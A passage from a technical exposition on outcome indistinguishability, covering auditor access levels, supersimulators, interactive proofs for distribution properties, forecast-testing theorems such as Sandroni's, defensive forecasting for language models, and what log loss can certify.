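A developer can get both properties by alternating between correcting the averages and recalibrating, because each step lowers the squared error. If the learning algorithm used to find errors guarantees a correlation of at least 0.1 whenever it finds one, this takes on the order of 100 calls to the algorithm. For multi-calibration with a tolerance of 0.1, the best bound that Gopalan and colleagues cite is on the order of a million calls. Dwork and Tankala list several later results, some from 2025, that also use this combination in place of multi-calibration.

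### Who the guarantee leaves out

Suppose outcome 1 in the secret-key example means that a patient will relapse without treatment. A relapse counts as a loss of 1, and giving a drug that always prevents relapse counts as a loss of 0.2. The model gives everyone a ½ probability of relapse without treatment, so the best response to its predictions is to treat everyone.

| Rule | Expected loss on modelled outcomes | Expected loss on real outcomes |
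|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Treat nobody | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Treat a random half | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Treat patients with F(k, x) = 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

No efficient rule without the key can do practically any better than treating everyone, so a doctor without the key loses practically nothing by trusting the model. Someone with the key can use a rule that halves the real loss, but when that rule is evaluated on modelled outcomes, it appears no better than treating patients at random.

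The error costs more when the other party has the key. A bookmaker who relied on the model would offer even odds on each patient's outcome. Customers who can't compute anything beyond the family's tests would break even on average, to within the tolerance. A customer with the key would win every bet and, by staking everything each time, turn one coin into 1,048,576 after 20 bets, even though the model implies that every betting strategy has an expected gain of zero.

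The guarantee still holds in this case, because it covers only rules in the family, and betting on F(k, x) is not one of them. So before relying on the model's odds, the bookmaker has to consider what the customers might be able to compute. The customer with the key might be whoever designed the process that generates the data, or someone who has found an attack on F.

The guarantee is also an average over the whole population, so it can allow rare but serious errors. Hu and colleagues discuss a classifier that tells a self-driving car whether the road is blocked. If important obstructions occur in fewer than 1% of images, a classifier with an overall error of 1% could miss all of them. A test for parked vehicles can detect this only if the tolerance ε is small enough. If parked vehicles appear in 0.5% of images, a classifier that misses all of them still passes with ε = 0.01. But with well-chosen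 tests, a low advantage can matter more than a low average error. Hu and colleagues would sometimes prefer a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 to one with 0.1 for both.

The bookmaker's one remedy that does not require finding the key is to add the winning customer's bets to the records. Each bet reveals F(k, x) before the outcome is known, so a test that compares the bet with the outcome has an advantage of ½ on a single record.

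## What an evaluator gains from access, richer data or a proof

The bookmaker can show that the model is wrong by adding the winning customer's bets to the records. An evaluator without such a customer can still ask for more access to the model. Dwork and colleagues illustrate the options with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or drawn from the program's probabilities, and runs tests to determine which. The table lists the information available to the tests at each level of access, and an upper bound on the size a predictor needs to pass them.

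| Access | What each test receives | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | a patient's file and an outcome | on the order of s/ε² |
| Predictions | also the prediction for that patient | on the order of s/ε² |
| Queries | also predictions for q patients of the test's choice | s·q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Code | also the whole program | d^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

Here ε is the tolerance, s is the size of the tests and d is the number of bits in a patient's file. In the last row, the tests' size may be any fixed polynomial in d and the length of the program. None of the bounds depends on how complex Nature is.

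Queries can expose an error that a board can't detect from records and predictions alone. Suppose patients come in equal numbers from two hospitals, and a patient's outcome is F(k, x) at both. The predictor contains the key k but uses it only for the first hospital, and gives every patient at the second a probability of ½. To a board without the key, outcomes at the second hospital look like coin tosses, which is consistent with that prediction. But a board that can make queries can take a file from the second hospital, change the hospital's name to the first and ask for a prediction. The answer is F(k, x), which matches every real outcome and half of those generated from the predictor's probabilities. A test that outputs 1 for second-hospital patients whose outcome matches has an advantage of ¼. A board with the predictor's code could read the key directly.

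### Why more access makes passing expensive

Each round of the construction for the lower levels adds two copies of a successful test to the predictor. If the test makes q queries, each copy must contain q copies of the current predictor to answer them, so each round multiplies the predictor's size by about 2q + 1 instead of adding a fixed amount. With ten queries and a tolerance of 0.25, there are at most four rounds, and the final predictor is up to 30,000 times the size of the test. With a tolerance of 0.05, there may be 100 rounds, and the bound is about 10¹³¹ times the size of the test, compared with 300 times without queries.

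Code access is worse for the developer, because the tests grow with the predictor. If a test may be as large as the square of the predictor's size, each round roughly squares the predictor's size, and four rounds turn 1,000 gates into 10⁴⁸. A much smaller predictor can pass tests that use only a little of the code. If the code's length adds no more than about its square root to a test's size, a predictor with on the order of s/ε⁴ gates is enough.

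A wrong predictor can pass even when the evaluator has the code. In the original secret-key example, the program always outputs ½ and contains nothing about the key. Neither querying it nor reading its code helps an efficient test, even though the predictions are wrong by ½ on average. Access helped in the hospital example because the predictor contained information about Nature that its predictions didn't reflect, but access can't provide information that the developer never had.

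### Checking hard answers with easier ones

Dwork and colleagues show that much of the growth from queries is unavoidable if counting cliques is hard, in which case a wasteful construction doesn't fully explain the huge predictors in the table. A *k-clique* in a friendship network is a group of k people who are all friends with each other. The fastest known methods for counting k-cliques among n people take at least on the order of n^(2k/3) steps. For 12-cliques among 1,000 people, this is 10²⁴ steps.

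Checking such a count is easy for someone who can get reliable counts of slightly smaller cliques. Let C_j(G) be the number of j-cliques in a network G, and let G_v be the network formed by person v's friends. Then

j × C_j(G) = Σ C_(j−1)(G_v), summed over every person v

Every j-clique that contains v consists of v and a (j−1)-clique among v's friends, so the sum counts each j-clique once for each of its j members. For example, if five people are all friends, each person's four friends form four triangles, so the sum is 20. Dividing by 4 gives 5, the correct number of 4-cliques.

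Now suppose each record consists of a network and a level j between 3 and k, and Nature's outcome depends on the number of j-cliques. (Outcomes are single bits, so the record also includes a random string that selects which binary digits of the count to add up. A few such bits are enough to recover the count.) There is one test for each level:

- For level 3, the test counts the triangles itself and checks the outcome.
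- For a higher level j, it asks the predictor about the (j−1)-cliques in each of the n friends' networks, adds up the answers, divides by j and checks the outcome.

The test at every level takes about n³ steps, or a billion for 1,000 people. A predictor that passes the level 3 test must be right about triangles, so the level 4 test can rely on its answers about them. A predictor that also passes the level 4 test must be right about 4-cliques, and so on up to k. If a predictor is wrong, the test for the lowest level where it errs will detect this, because the answers that test relies on are correct.

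The full proof has to allow for occasional errors, since a predictor can pass with a few wrong answers, and those might be the ones about the friends' networks. The tests therefore use a method by Goldreich and Guy Rothblum that recovers the count for any network from answers about random-looking networks, as long as fewer than about a quarter of those answers are wrong. With a tolerance of 1/(100k), a predictor that passes must be right, after rounding, on at least 94% of random inputs at every level, which is accurate enough for the next level's test.

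A predictor that passes all these tests therefore amounts to a program for counting k-cliques. If the known methods are close to the best possible, it needs at least on the order of 10²⁴ steps to count 12-cliques among 1,000 people. A predictor of size s/ε², or roughly 10¹⁵, would be enough to pass tests of the same size that can't make queries.

The assumption about cliques is unproved, but counting cliques much faster would refute another conjecture, that the time needed to count the solutions of a 3-SAT problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version that assumes only that BPP differs from PSPACE, meaning that some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no polynomial-time randomised algorithm. Under this assumption, there is a Nature and a polynomial-sized set of fast tests with queries such that no polynomial-time predictor can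 pass them all. However, sampling from that Nature may take exponential time, and the tolerance has to shrink as the records get longer.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-assessment programs, such as those used in courts, should at least be able to query them. The theorem is good evidence that queries can make an efficient test much more powerful. It doesn't show how often they will, because the proof uses a Nature in which each answer helps check a harder one, and records of reoffending may have no such structure. Even so, an auditor could look for pairs of people whose predictions ought to be related, like the patients at the two hospitals.

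### Predictors that pass tests larger than themselves

A test that reads all of a predictor's code is larger than the predictor. The theorem about code access therefore already implied that some predictors pass tests larger than themselves, as Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, point out. They call such a predictor a *supersimulator*. This doesn't contradict the counterexample by Trevisan and colleagues, who chose Nature after fixing the size:

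- **Size fixed first (false).** For every size s and every Nature, some predictor of size s passes all tests of size s¹⁰⁰.
- **Supersimulators (true).** For every deterministic Nature, there is a size s at which some predictor passes all tests of size s¹⁰⁰. The range in which s must lie doesn't depend on Nature.

An example with s² in place of s¹⁰⁰ shows why the two statements are consistent. Suppose Nature's function takes a million gates to compute and looks random to every smaller circuit. A predictor with 1,000 gates fails, because a test with slightly over a million gates (a small excess we can allow here) can compute the function and compare it with the outcome. A predictor with 100 gates faces tests of only about 10,000 gates, so it can pass by answering ½ for everyone. A predictor with a million gates can also pass, by computing the function. Someone who knows the predictor's size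 in advance can choose a Nature that makes predictors of that size fail, but no single Nature does this for every size.

So an evaluator can't guarantee success by using tests much larger than the model, even as large as the hundredth power of the model's size. A larger test may still expose a particular model, as it does the one with 1,000 gates. Supersimulators also make the level of access matter less. A test large enough to contain the predictor can compute the predictions itself, and one with room for q copies can answer q queries. A predictor that passes all tests of that size is therefore approximately calibrated and passes the corresponding tests with queries. In practice, an evaluator needs the predictor's code to write such a test.

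### What efficient tests can learn from a few samples

Dwork and Tankala also use supersimulators to describe what an efficient test can detect from a small sample. Suppose Nature is an unknown function f that gives each n-bit string an outcome of 0 or 1. A tester receives m random strings with their outcomes and must decide whether f has some property, such as giving outcome 1 to at least 60% of strings. It must accept with probability at least ⅔ if f has the property, and reject with probability at least ⅔ if every function with the property differs from f on more than a fraction ε of strings.

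Blais and Yoshida proved in 2019 that a fixed number of samples is enough to test a property if and only if the property depends, to a close approximation, only on f's average values in a fixed number of groups of strings. But the groups may be so irregular that finding which one a string belongs to takes exponential time. Dwork and Tankala show that if the tester is a circuit of size s, there are suitable groups that a circuit of size 2^(O(m))·s can recognise. Conversely, if a small circuit can recognise the groups, a tester can sort its samples into them, average the outcomes in each and decide from the averages.

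With a fixed number of samples, an efficient test can measure only average outcomes in groups that an efficient program can recognise. In the secret-key example, someone with the key can recognise the strings with F(k, x) = 1, where the average outcome is 1, but every large group that people without it can efficiently recognise has an average close to ½.

However, the number of groups may be as large as 2^(2^(O(m))). Even if the hidden constant is 1, ten samples allow about 10³⁰⁸ groups, so this result is of little use for samples of ordinary size. Another theorem in the same paper applies to those samples. If a circuit of size s can test a property with m samples, then the property is nearly the same as being hard to distinguish from at least one predictor on a fixed list. Each predictor has size on the order of m²s, and "hard to distinguish" means that no circuit of size s has an output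 whose correlation with the predictor's errors is above 1/(13m). An efficient tester therefore in effect checks whether Nature resembles one of a set of simple models, and those models may be wrong about nearly every individual.

### New measurements

All these limits assume that each person's record stays the same. Dwork and colleagues point out that records can identify everyone uniquely and still lack the relevant information. A genome distinguishes almost any two people but doesn't determine whether someone will repay a loan. In other cases, the record contains the information, but extracting it takes too much computation, as in the secret-key example.

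Suppose researchers find a blood marker that equals F(k, x) in 80% of patients, with errors that occur at random. An evaluator who adds the marker to the records can use a simple test that outputs 1 if the marker equals the outcome. The test outputs 1 for 80% of real records and 50% of generated ones, so the model that gives everyone a probability of ½ fails with an advantage of 0.3. No efficient test on the old records could detect anything wrong with that model. Taking blood is also far less work than searching through 2¹²⁸ keys.

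The developer can then continue the earlier construction from the old predictor. One round raises the prediction to 0.8 for patients whose marker is 1 and lowers it to 0.2 for the others. The mean squared distance from the truth falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The total number of rounds still stays within the earlier limit of 100 for a tolerance of 0.05, however many measurements researchers add.

An evaluator who reports a passed test should state which measurements the test used. Adding a new measurement might not help. If it is independent of the outcome given the data already recorded, the model will pass again and be no closer to the truth.

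### Proofs from someone who knows more

Sometimes another party, such as the owner of a large dataset, knows far more about Nature than the evaluator. The evaluator may not trust this party but can still ask it for a proof. Chiesa and Gur introduced *interactive proofs* for properties of distributions in 2018. A *prover* makes a claim about a distribution over N outcomes, and a *verifier* with a limited number of samples from that distribution questions the prover. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with high probability. If the claim is far from true, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover answers.

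In the simplest protocol, the prover sends the probability of every outcome. The verifier checks that the stated distribution has the claimed property, then uses on the order of √N samples to test whether that distribution is close to Nature. This saves samples, but the message contains N numbers.

The lecture slides *Your Data is Blue, But Can You Prove it?* describe a protocol with a much shorter message for the claim that Nature is uniform over some half of the N outcomes. Without a prover, testing this claim takes on the order of N^(2/3) samples. Counting pairs of equal draws is not enough, because other distributions can produce them at the same rate. Suppose a distribution gives N/6 outcomes probability 3/N each and another N/2 outcomes probability 1/N each. Two draws from it are equal with probability 2/N, the same as if the claim were true, but its total variation distance from every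 distribution that fits the claim is at least ⅓. Triples of equal draws do occur at a different rate, but they are rare until the sample reaches about N^(2/3).

With a prover, the verifier proceeds as follows.

1. Draw on the order of √N samples from Nature and check that pairs coincide at a rate of about 2/N.
2. Draw 100 more samples from Nature and 100 uniformly from all N outcomes. Shuffle them together and send them to the prover.
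3. Ask the prover to label each one with its probability under Nature, which should be either 2/N or 0.
4. Check that all 100 samples from Nature have the label 2/N, and that about half of the uniform ones do.

(The slides use on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples of each kind in the second step, where ε is the distance that the verifier wants to detect.)

An honest prover passes easily. Suppose instead that Nature is the distribution in the example, which can produce two thirds of all outcomes. A prover who labels all of these 2/N will give that label to about 67 of the uniform samples instead of 50. To bring the number down to 50, the prover must label N/6 of the outcomes Nature can produce 0. Each sample from Nature falls among these with probability at least ⅙, so the chance that all 100 miss them is at most (⅚)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 80 million. The verifier has shuffled the two kinds of sample,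 so the prover can't avoid this by treating them differently.

Ignoring constants, the prover reduces the number of samples needed for a trillion outcomes from 100 million to a million. The reduction is larger for harder properties. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) notes that estimating the entropy, the number of possible outcomes or the distance from uniform takes nearly N samples without a prover and about √N with a two-message proof.

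Later work covers almost any property. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) gives protocols for properties that a shallow circuit can decide from a full description of the distribution, but the verifier still needs about N^0.9 samples. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) reduces this to about √N/ε² samples and four messages. Its protocol works for any property where a polynomial-time program, given a full description of a distribution, can approximate how far that distribution is from having the property. The prover first commits to a description of the distribution by sending a short code, or *hash*, computed from it. The verifier then checks that the description is close to Nature and has the property. The protocol assumes that no efficient program can find two descriptions with the same hash,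 since a prover who found them might switch between them.

These protocols do not help a developer who wants to prove that a fully specified model is correct. An honest prover's answers would depend only on the model, which the verifier also knows, so the verifier could work them out alone. Chiesa and Gur used this argument to show that a proof of uniformity needs as many samples as a test without a prover, on the order of √N.

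Proving that a model is *wrong* can take much less work. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which the verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose between Nature and the model, sends the prover a draw from the chosen one, and asks which it came from. If the total variation distance between the two is D, the best possible prover is right with probability (1 + D)/2. The number of rounds needed depends on D but not on the number of outcomes.

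In the secret-key example, the verifier can send the prover batches of 20 records, with each batch either all real or all generated. A prover with the key will almost always identify the source. If the model were correct, nobody could do better than guessing, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row would be 1 in 1,024. Ten rounds use at most 200 real records, so the prover can convince the verifier that the model is incorrect with little data and without revealing the key.

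A verifier who follows the rules learns almost nothing else, because the prover's answers only repeat the results of the verifier's own coin tosses. But a dishonest verifier could send 19 real records with a new patient's file and a guessed outcome. The prover's answer would show whether the guess was right and therefore reveal F(k, x) for that patient. Canonne and colleagues prove secrecy only against honest verifiers and leave protection against dishonest ones as an open problem.

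## Forecasts tested against a single record of events

Most of the tests so far compare how often an algorithm outputs 1 on many records from Nature and on many from the model. Someone evaluating a weather forecaster has only one record, because each day happens once. A year yields one sequence of 365 forecasts and one of outcomes. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) describe the difficulty as judging stated probabilities when only outcomes are observable.

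A test of such a record gives a single verdict. An algorithm that outputs 1 on half of Nature's records might help to expose a model if there were thousands of records, but its output on one record is almost no evidence. Researchers on forecast testing therefore use pass–fail tests that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities must pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever Nature is. This protects real experts without requiring the evaluator to know anything about Nature. But the model now only has to pass, rather than match Nature's rate of 1s, and it may pass more often than a forecaster who announces the true probabilities.

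### Calibration without knowledge

The best-known test of this kind is calibration. For example, rain should fall on about 30% of the days with a forecast of about 30%. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that forecasts that match the true probabilities pass this test in the long run. They also pass on any infinite selection of days, as long as the choice of each day doesn't depend on that day's weather.

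Some uninformative forecasts pass too. If it rains every other day, a forecast of 50% every day is calibrated, and so is the perfect forecast that alternates between 100% and 0%. Foster and Hart (2023) use this pair to show how weak a requirement calibration is. But the forecaster who always says 50% had to know that it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster who knows nothing seems unable to guarantee calibration. Suppose the forecaster follows a fixed rule, and it rains exactly when the forecast is 50% or lower. Then every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Oakes (1985) used a similar construction to show that no fixed rule is calibrated for every possible sequence of events.

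Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can avoid this by randomising. The forecaster chooses each forecast partly by chance, and Nature must settle the day's weather without seeing the result. The calibration score is

C = Σ (share of days with forecast p) × (frequency of rain on those days − p)²

where the sum runs over all the forecasts p in use. Under the fixed rule, C is at least ¼. In their survey *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra show that a randomising forecaster who uses multiples of 1/k can keep the expected score at or below 1/k on every sequence of weather, if the number of days is much larger than k³. With whole percentages, this means a score of 0.01 after many more than a million days.

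An evaluator can also check calibration on selected days. Suppose two dry days always follow two wet ones, and vice versa. A forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated overall, and on even and odd days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecast is not calibrated on the days picked by a rule that selects those that follow two dry ones. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a forecaster who knows nothing about Nature can eventually be calibrated on the days picked by every selection rule that a computer program can carry out. The survey points out that calibrated forecasts agree with past outcomes but need not match the true probabilities of future ones.

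### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that no test can do better than calibration if it decides after a fixed number of days and is very likely to pass correct forecasts, whatever the true probabilities are. If correct forecasts pass with probability at least 1 − ε, then some randomised forecaster who knows nothing about Nature passes with nearly that probability or higher on every possible sequence of outcomes.

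In a simple five-day test, a forecaster fails if the weather every day is the kind that was less likely according to that day's forecast. (If the forecast is exactly 50%, dry weather counts as less likely.) On each day, the true probability of the less likely weather is at most ½, so a forecaster who announces the true probabilities fails with probability at most 1/32. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule is certain to fail if the less likely weather occurs every day. But a forecaster can instead toss a coin each morning to choose between forecasting a 49% and a 51% chance of rain. Whatever the weather, it is the less likely kind under that day's forecast with probability ½, so this forecaster passes with probability 31/32, the minimum that the test guarantees to a forecaster who announces the true probabilities.

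The general proof treats the test as a game. Nature chooses the weather for n days, the forecaster chooses a rule for making forecasts, and the forecaster's payoff is the probability of passing.

1. Suppose Nature has to move first. It may choose at random among many distributions of weather, but it must announce how it will choose.
2. A random choice among distributions is itself a single distribution, P. The forecaster can therefore work out the probability of rain each day under P, given the weather so far.
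3. These are the true probabilities, so the forecaster who announces them passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
4. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter in such a game if both sides may randomise. The forecaster can do as well, or arbitrarily nearly as well, by choosing a random mixture of rules before Nature moves.
5. That one mixture works against every strategy of Nature's, including one that fixes a particular sequence in advance.

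Sandroni uses Fan's version of the minimax theorem, which applies because the test decides in finite time. The forecaster has to know the test. But if the evaluator secretly picks one of several such tests at random, with probabilities the forecaster knows, the random choice amounts to another test that the true model passes, so the theorem still applies.

Even given the theorem, a forecaster who passes may be knowledgeable. A pass can be informative if the evaluator has good reason to believe that the forecaster wasn't trying to pass this particular test. That belief is hard to justify when a developer adjusts a model until it passes a published test.

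### Escapes and their costs

**Assumptions about Nature.** Suppose the evaluator knows that each day's weather is an independent toss of the same coin, and the forecaster must state the coin's probability of rain in advance. After 10,000 days, the forecaster passes if the frequency of rain is within 0.015 of that number. A forecaster who states the true probability passes at least 99.7% of the time, while someone who picks a number at random passes about 3% of the time. The proof of Sandroni's theorem fails here because a random choice between two coins is not itself a coin of the permitted kind, so the test doesn't have to pass a forecaster who correctly describes such a mixture. If the assumption about the weather is false, however, an expert may fail.

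Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, ask the forecaster to submit, before the first day, a theory that gives the probability of every event after every possible history. The test uses an infinite sequence of outcomes, and the theory passes if the sequence falls in a set assigned to that theory. If the theory is that rain has probability 0.3 each day, independently, the set could be all sequences in which the frequency of rain tends to 0.3. The set has probability 1 under the theory, and all but a topologically small collection of other possible true distributions give it probability 0.

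A forecaster might still pass by choosing a theory at random. Dekel and Feinberg construct a version of the test in which every such strategy fails for certain on uncountably many sequences. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, which can't be proved or refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. If the evaluator accepts a small chance of failing the true theory, a bad theory can fail in finite time, but no theory can pass in finite time. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, tests of this kind can take extremely long to fail a theory. A topologically small set can still have high probability. For example, the set of sequences with a rain frequency of 0.3 is topologically small but has probability 1 under the theory.

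These tests depend on the forecasts that would have been made if the weather had been different. Shmaya proved in 2008 that if the evaluator sees only the forecasts actually made, an ignorant forecaster can pass every test in a very broad class (the Borel tests), even if the test uses the whole infinite record.

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a test that identifies which of two forecasters knows the true distribution, to any desired precision and within a fixed finite time. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), either the test picks the informed forecaster or the other forecaster's predictions are close to the informed forecaster's.

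A simple version of the test multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to the weather that occurred. A forecaster wins if their product is at least 20 times the other's. When the informed forecaster announces the true probabilities, the ratio of the uninformed forecaster's product to the informed forecaster's is at most 1 on average, so the uninformed forecaster wins with probability at most 1/20. Suppose the true probability of rain alternates between 70% and 30%, and the uninformed forecaster always announces 50%. After 200 days, the informed forecaster has about a 99% chance of winning.

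According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Sandroni's result holds because, with one forecaster, a random choice among distributions is equivalent to a single distribution. This equivalence fails when there is also an informed rival. If a coin toss determines whether the climate is wet or dry, the uninformed forecaster can only average the two, but the rival knows which one it is.

The comparison relies on one forecaster being informed. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2009 that several ignorant forecasters can all pass, without coordinating, if the test must pass any forecaster who knows the truth. The test in Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when a rival makes a particular forecast. A true expert always passes, and a false one fails under all but a topologically small set of Natures. A related test prevents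 several false experts from all manipulating it at once, even when no true expert is present, but it fails some true experts.

An evaluator can also replace the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) gives conditions under which an expert who can gather information will accept such a contract and a charlatan will refuse it. The evaluator then has to rely on the forecaster's response to incentives as well as on the data.

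Sandroni's proof shows that a successful strategy exists, but not that a forecaster with limited computation could carry it out. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a fast test that a forecaster who doesn't know how the events are generated can pass only by solving a computationally hard problem.

The factoring test treats the sequence of outcomes as a number m followed by a list of other numbers. The forecaster fails only if the list is the prime factorisation of m and the forecasts gave that list a probability below ε once m was known. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, because each m has only one correct list, and this forecaster fails only if that list appears despite having a true probability below ε.

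A forecaster who passes on every sequence must give the correct factors of every number m a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor m by drawing lists of factors at random from the forecasts. With ε = 0.05, 60 draws would include the correct list about 95% of the time. Fortnow and Vohra also give a linear-time test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. The test's outcomes encode a conversation between a prover and a verifier.

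Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, limit this escape by proving that if Nature is a polynomial-time algorithm, an ignorant polynomial-time forecaster can pass every polynomial-time test that the truth passes. If factoring is hard, the theorem can't cover an example of Fortnow and Vohra's, in which Nature picks two large primes at random and outputs their product followed by the primes, even though an efficient program can generate the data. Nature has the primes before it outputs their product, but a forecaster with only the record would have to factor the product to work out the true probabilities. So limiting computation helps when Nature uses hidden information of this kind, but it isn't a general remedy for tests of efficient forecasters.

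### Generating outcomes defensively

The proof of Sandroni's theorem gives no practical algorithm, but efficient ones exist for some useful families of tests. In 2005 Vovk and colleagues introduced *defensive forecasting*, in which the forecaster chooses each forecast to correct past errors instead of estimating Nature's probabilities. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the method to text tokens, numbers and vectors.

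In each round t, the model sees features xₜ, such as the text so far, and produces a distribution μₜ over the next outcome. Nature then reveals the real outcome yₜ. A test f gives a number that may depend on the features, the outcome and a summary pₜ of the model's distribution. After T rounds, its gap is

gap(f) = | Σ f(xₜ, pₜ, yₜ) − Σ average of f(xₜ, pₜ, ỹₜ) |

where ỹₜ is an outcome drawn from μₜ. If the model randomises its choice of distribution, both sums also average over that choice. Farina and Perdomo's definition of *online outcome indistinguishability* requires gap(f)/T to approach 0 for every test in the family, whatever outcomes Nature chooses. Like outcome indistinguishability for a fixed population, this compares average test outputs instead of giving a pass or a fail. The averages are over the rounds of one record, so the evaluator doesn't need repeated draws from Nature.

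Even if the outcomes came from the model, chance would make the gap about √T. Farina and Perdomo's algorithm keeps the gap on the order of √T for any outcomes, so it is at most a constant factor larger than a correct model's typical gap.

A simple case shows how this works. Let y be 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, let p be the forecast, and let the vector φ contain the day's features. The forecaster keeps a running total M of φ(y − p). A linear test with weights w has a gap of |w·M|, so every such gap is small if M is short. Each day changes the squared length of M to

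|M|² + |φ|²(y − p)² + 2(φ·M)(y − p)

The forecaster announces p = 1 if φ·M is positive and p = 0 otherwise. The last term is then never positive, whatever the weather. If |φ|² is at most G, the squared length of M grows by at most G a day, so after T days the gap is at most |w|√(GT).

This forecaster always gives a 0% or 100% chance of rain. If the only feature is the constant 1, it predicts a dry first day and then repeats the previous day's weather. The number of rainy days it predicts never differs from the actual number by more than 1, so it passes the test of overall frequency almost perfectly. If a fair coin toss determines each day's weather, the forecaster is wrong half of the time, which a calibration check would reveal. When tests can also use the forecast as an input, the forecaster has to randomise more carefully. Farina and Perdomo use recent optimisation methods to find a suitable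 random choice efficiently.

### Tokens and rainfall

For language, Farina and Perdomo consider tests that are linear functions of a fixed embedding, meaning a list of numbers that an existing network computes from the text so far. Their guarantee for each such test h is

gap/T ≤ 4‖h‖√(G/T)

where ‖h‖ measures the size of the test's weights and G is the largest squared length of an embedding. With ‖h‖ = G = 1, the bound is 4/√T, so an error of 0.01 takes 160,000 tokens. (The paper's general theorem gives half this bound here, which reduces the number to 40,000.) The size of the vocabulary doesn't matter, but the features do. With 1,000 features that are each 1 or −1, G is 1,000, and the same formula requires 160 million tokens.

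The tests in this example don't receive the model's distribution, so a model that gives probability 1 to a single token every time can meet the bound, like the forecaster who always announces 0% or 100%. Farina and Perdomo give a stronger version in which tests receive the whole distribution and can detect this overconfidence.

In the rainfall example, each day's outcome is a vector of 50 numbers, one for each US state, scaled to have length at most 1. The tests check whether the average rainfall predicted for each state is right in relation to the day's features, whether the predicted products of rainfall in pairs of states are right, and whether errors are uncorrelated with the predicted averages. A model that passes therefore reflects how often a storm in Massachusetts also reaches Rhode Island.

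The distribution that produces these averages can be very unlike that of real rainfall. For one state with a predicted mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, Farina and Perdomo's construction gives a rainfall of exactly 0.2 with probability 98.96%, 1 with probability 0.62%, and −1 with probability 0.42%. The mean and variance are correct, but some days have negative rainfall. If real rainfall almost never equals 0.2, a test that checks for exactly that value would have an advantage close to 0.99. For 50 states, the construction uses at most 101 points a day. If tests check only the means, it can return the mean every time.

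Farina and Perdomo state that their method doesn't guarantee closeness in statistical distance. In their setting the outcomes can be arbitrary, so there may be no true distribution for the model to be close to. In another of their examples, a hidden linear system generates the data, and the model passes linear tests of recent observations without recovering the system's equations.

### What linear tests leave out

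A linear test can detect only patterns that are linear in its features. Suppose each record contains two random bits, and the outcome is 1 exactly when they differ. A forecast of ½ passes every linear test of the two bits, because neither bit alone is correlated with the outcome. If a third feature indicates whether the bits differ, a linear test can achieve an advantage of ½.

An evaluator can also test combinations of features, but this weakens the guarantee for a given number of rounds. Farina and Perdomo consider forecasts of exam scores for students with n yes-or-no features, tested in every subgroup that a decision tree of depth r can define. The bound on the average error after T students scales as nʳ/√T. For 100 features and trees of depth 3, ignoring constants, the bound falls to 0.01 only after about 10¹⁶ students. In the secret-key example, no feasible list of combinations would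 reveal that the forecast of ½ is wrong.

The tests also average over the whole record, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A model might predict too much rain in the first half and too little in the second, and a test would detect this only if one of its features distinguished the two halves.

For language, xₜ consists of the tokens that actually appeared, so each generated token follows real text. The tests therefore also never cover passages in which the model continues from its own earlier output, where one unusual token can lead to others.

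## What likelihood and next-token loss can certify

Developers usually measure a language model's progress by its *log loss* on real text. The loss on one token is −log of the probability the model gave it, based on the real text before it instead of the model's own output. But the probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability Q(x) of a whole document x, so the losses on its tokens add up to −log Q(x). Only the true distribution over whole documents achieves the lowest possible average of this total. The developer doesn't have to choose any tests to compute the loss, so using it might seem to avoid the risk of leaving out the one test that would expose an incorrect model.

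### Entropy plus error

Let P be Nature's distribution and Q the model's. Averaging over documents from Nature gives

average of −log Q(x) = average of −log P(x) + average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The first term, H(P), is Nature's *entropy*, the loss from predicting with the true probabilities. No model can have a lower loss. The second term is the *KL divergence*, the extra loss from the model's errors. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the model is correct.

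In the town where days are sunny, cloudy or rainy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.485 bits a day. The model that gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a loss of 1.529 bits, so its KL divergence is 0.044 bits. (The unit is bits when the logarithm has base 2 and nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

An evaluator who knew the KL divergence could bound the total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2) with KL in nats. For the weather model, the bound is 0.12 and the true distance is 0.1. But the evaluator measures only the loss, 1.529 bits, which is the sum of the weather's entropy and the KL divergence. A perfect model of a town with slightly less predictable weather could have the same loss.

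### Text written with a secret key

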